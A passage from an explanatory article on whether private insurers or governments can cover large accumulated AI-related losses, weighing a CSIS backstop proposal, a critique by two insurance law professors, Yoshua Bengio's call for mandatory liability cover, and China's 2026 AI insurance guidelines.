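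Two professors of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, doubt that the problem is serious enough to need such a program. They argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop as it did for cyber risks. Their argument is plausible for ordinary losses but less convincing for accumulation, because we can infer little about 10,000 claims on the same day from a policy that pays a single claim today.

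CSIS replies that if the optimists are right, the government would never have to pay and its promise would cost nothing. This argument is weak because the promise would have value even if the disaster never came. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that taxpayers would have to pay $30 billion, the promise would be worth $30 million a year to the AI industry. The government could charge for it, as Britain does with Pool Re, but it would then have to price a risk that private insurers say they can't price. CSIS's suggestion to prepare the program now and start it only once better data exist is more sensible, though a disaster might happen before then.

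The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. This would give insurers a say in how developers test their models, which they mostly lack today. But if the law required $10 billion of cover while insurers offered a few hundred million, it would effectively ban developing the most capable models. A lower requirement would leave the largest losses uninsured, as they are now.

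In China, by contrast, four government agencies issued guidelines in March 2026 that name AI as a priority for specialized insurance, with reserves to support it. The aim is to speed up the use of AI. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for claims over AI-generated content, such as copyright infringement and the misuse of someone's image. CSIS mentions no Chinese policy that covers break-ins by agents.
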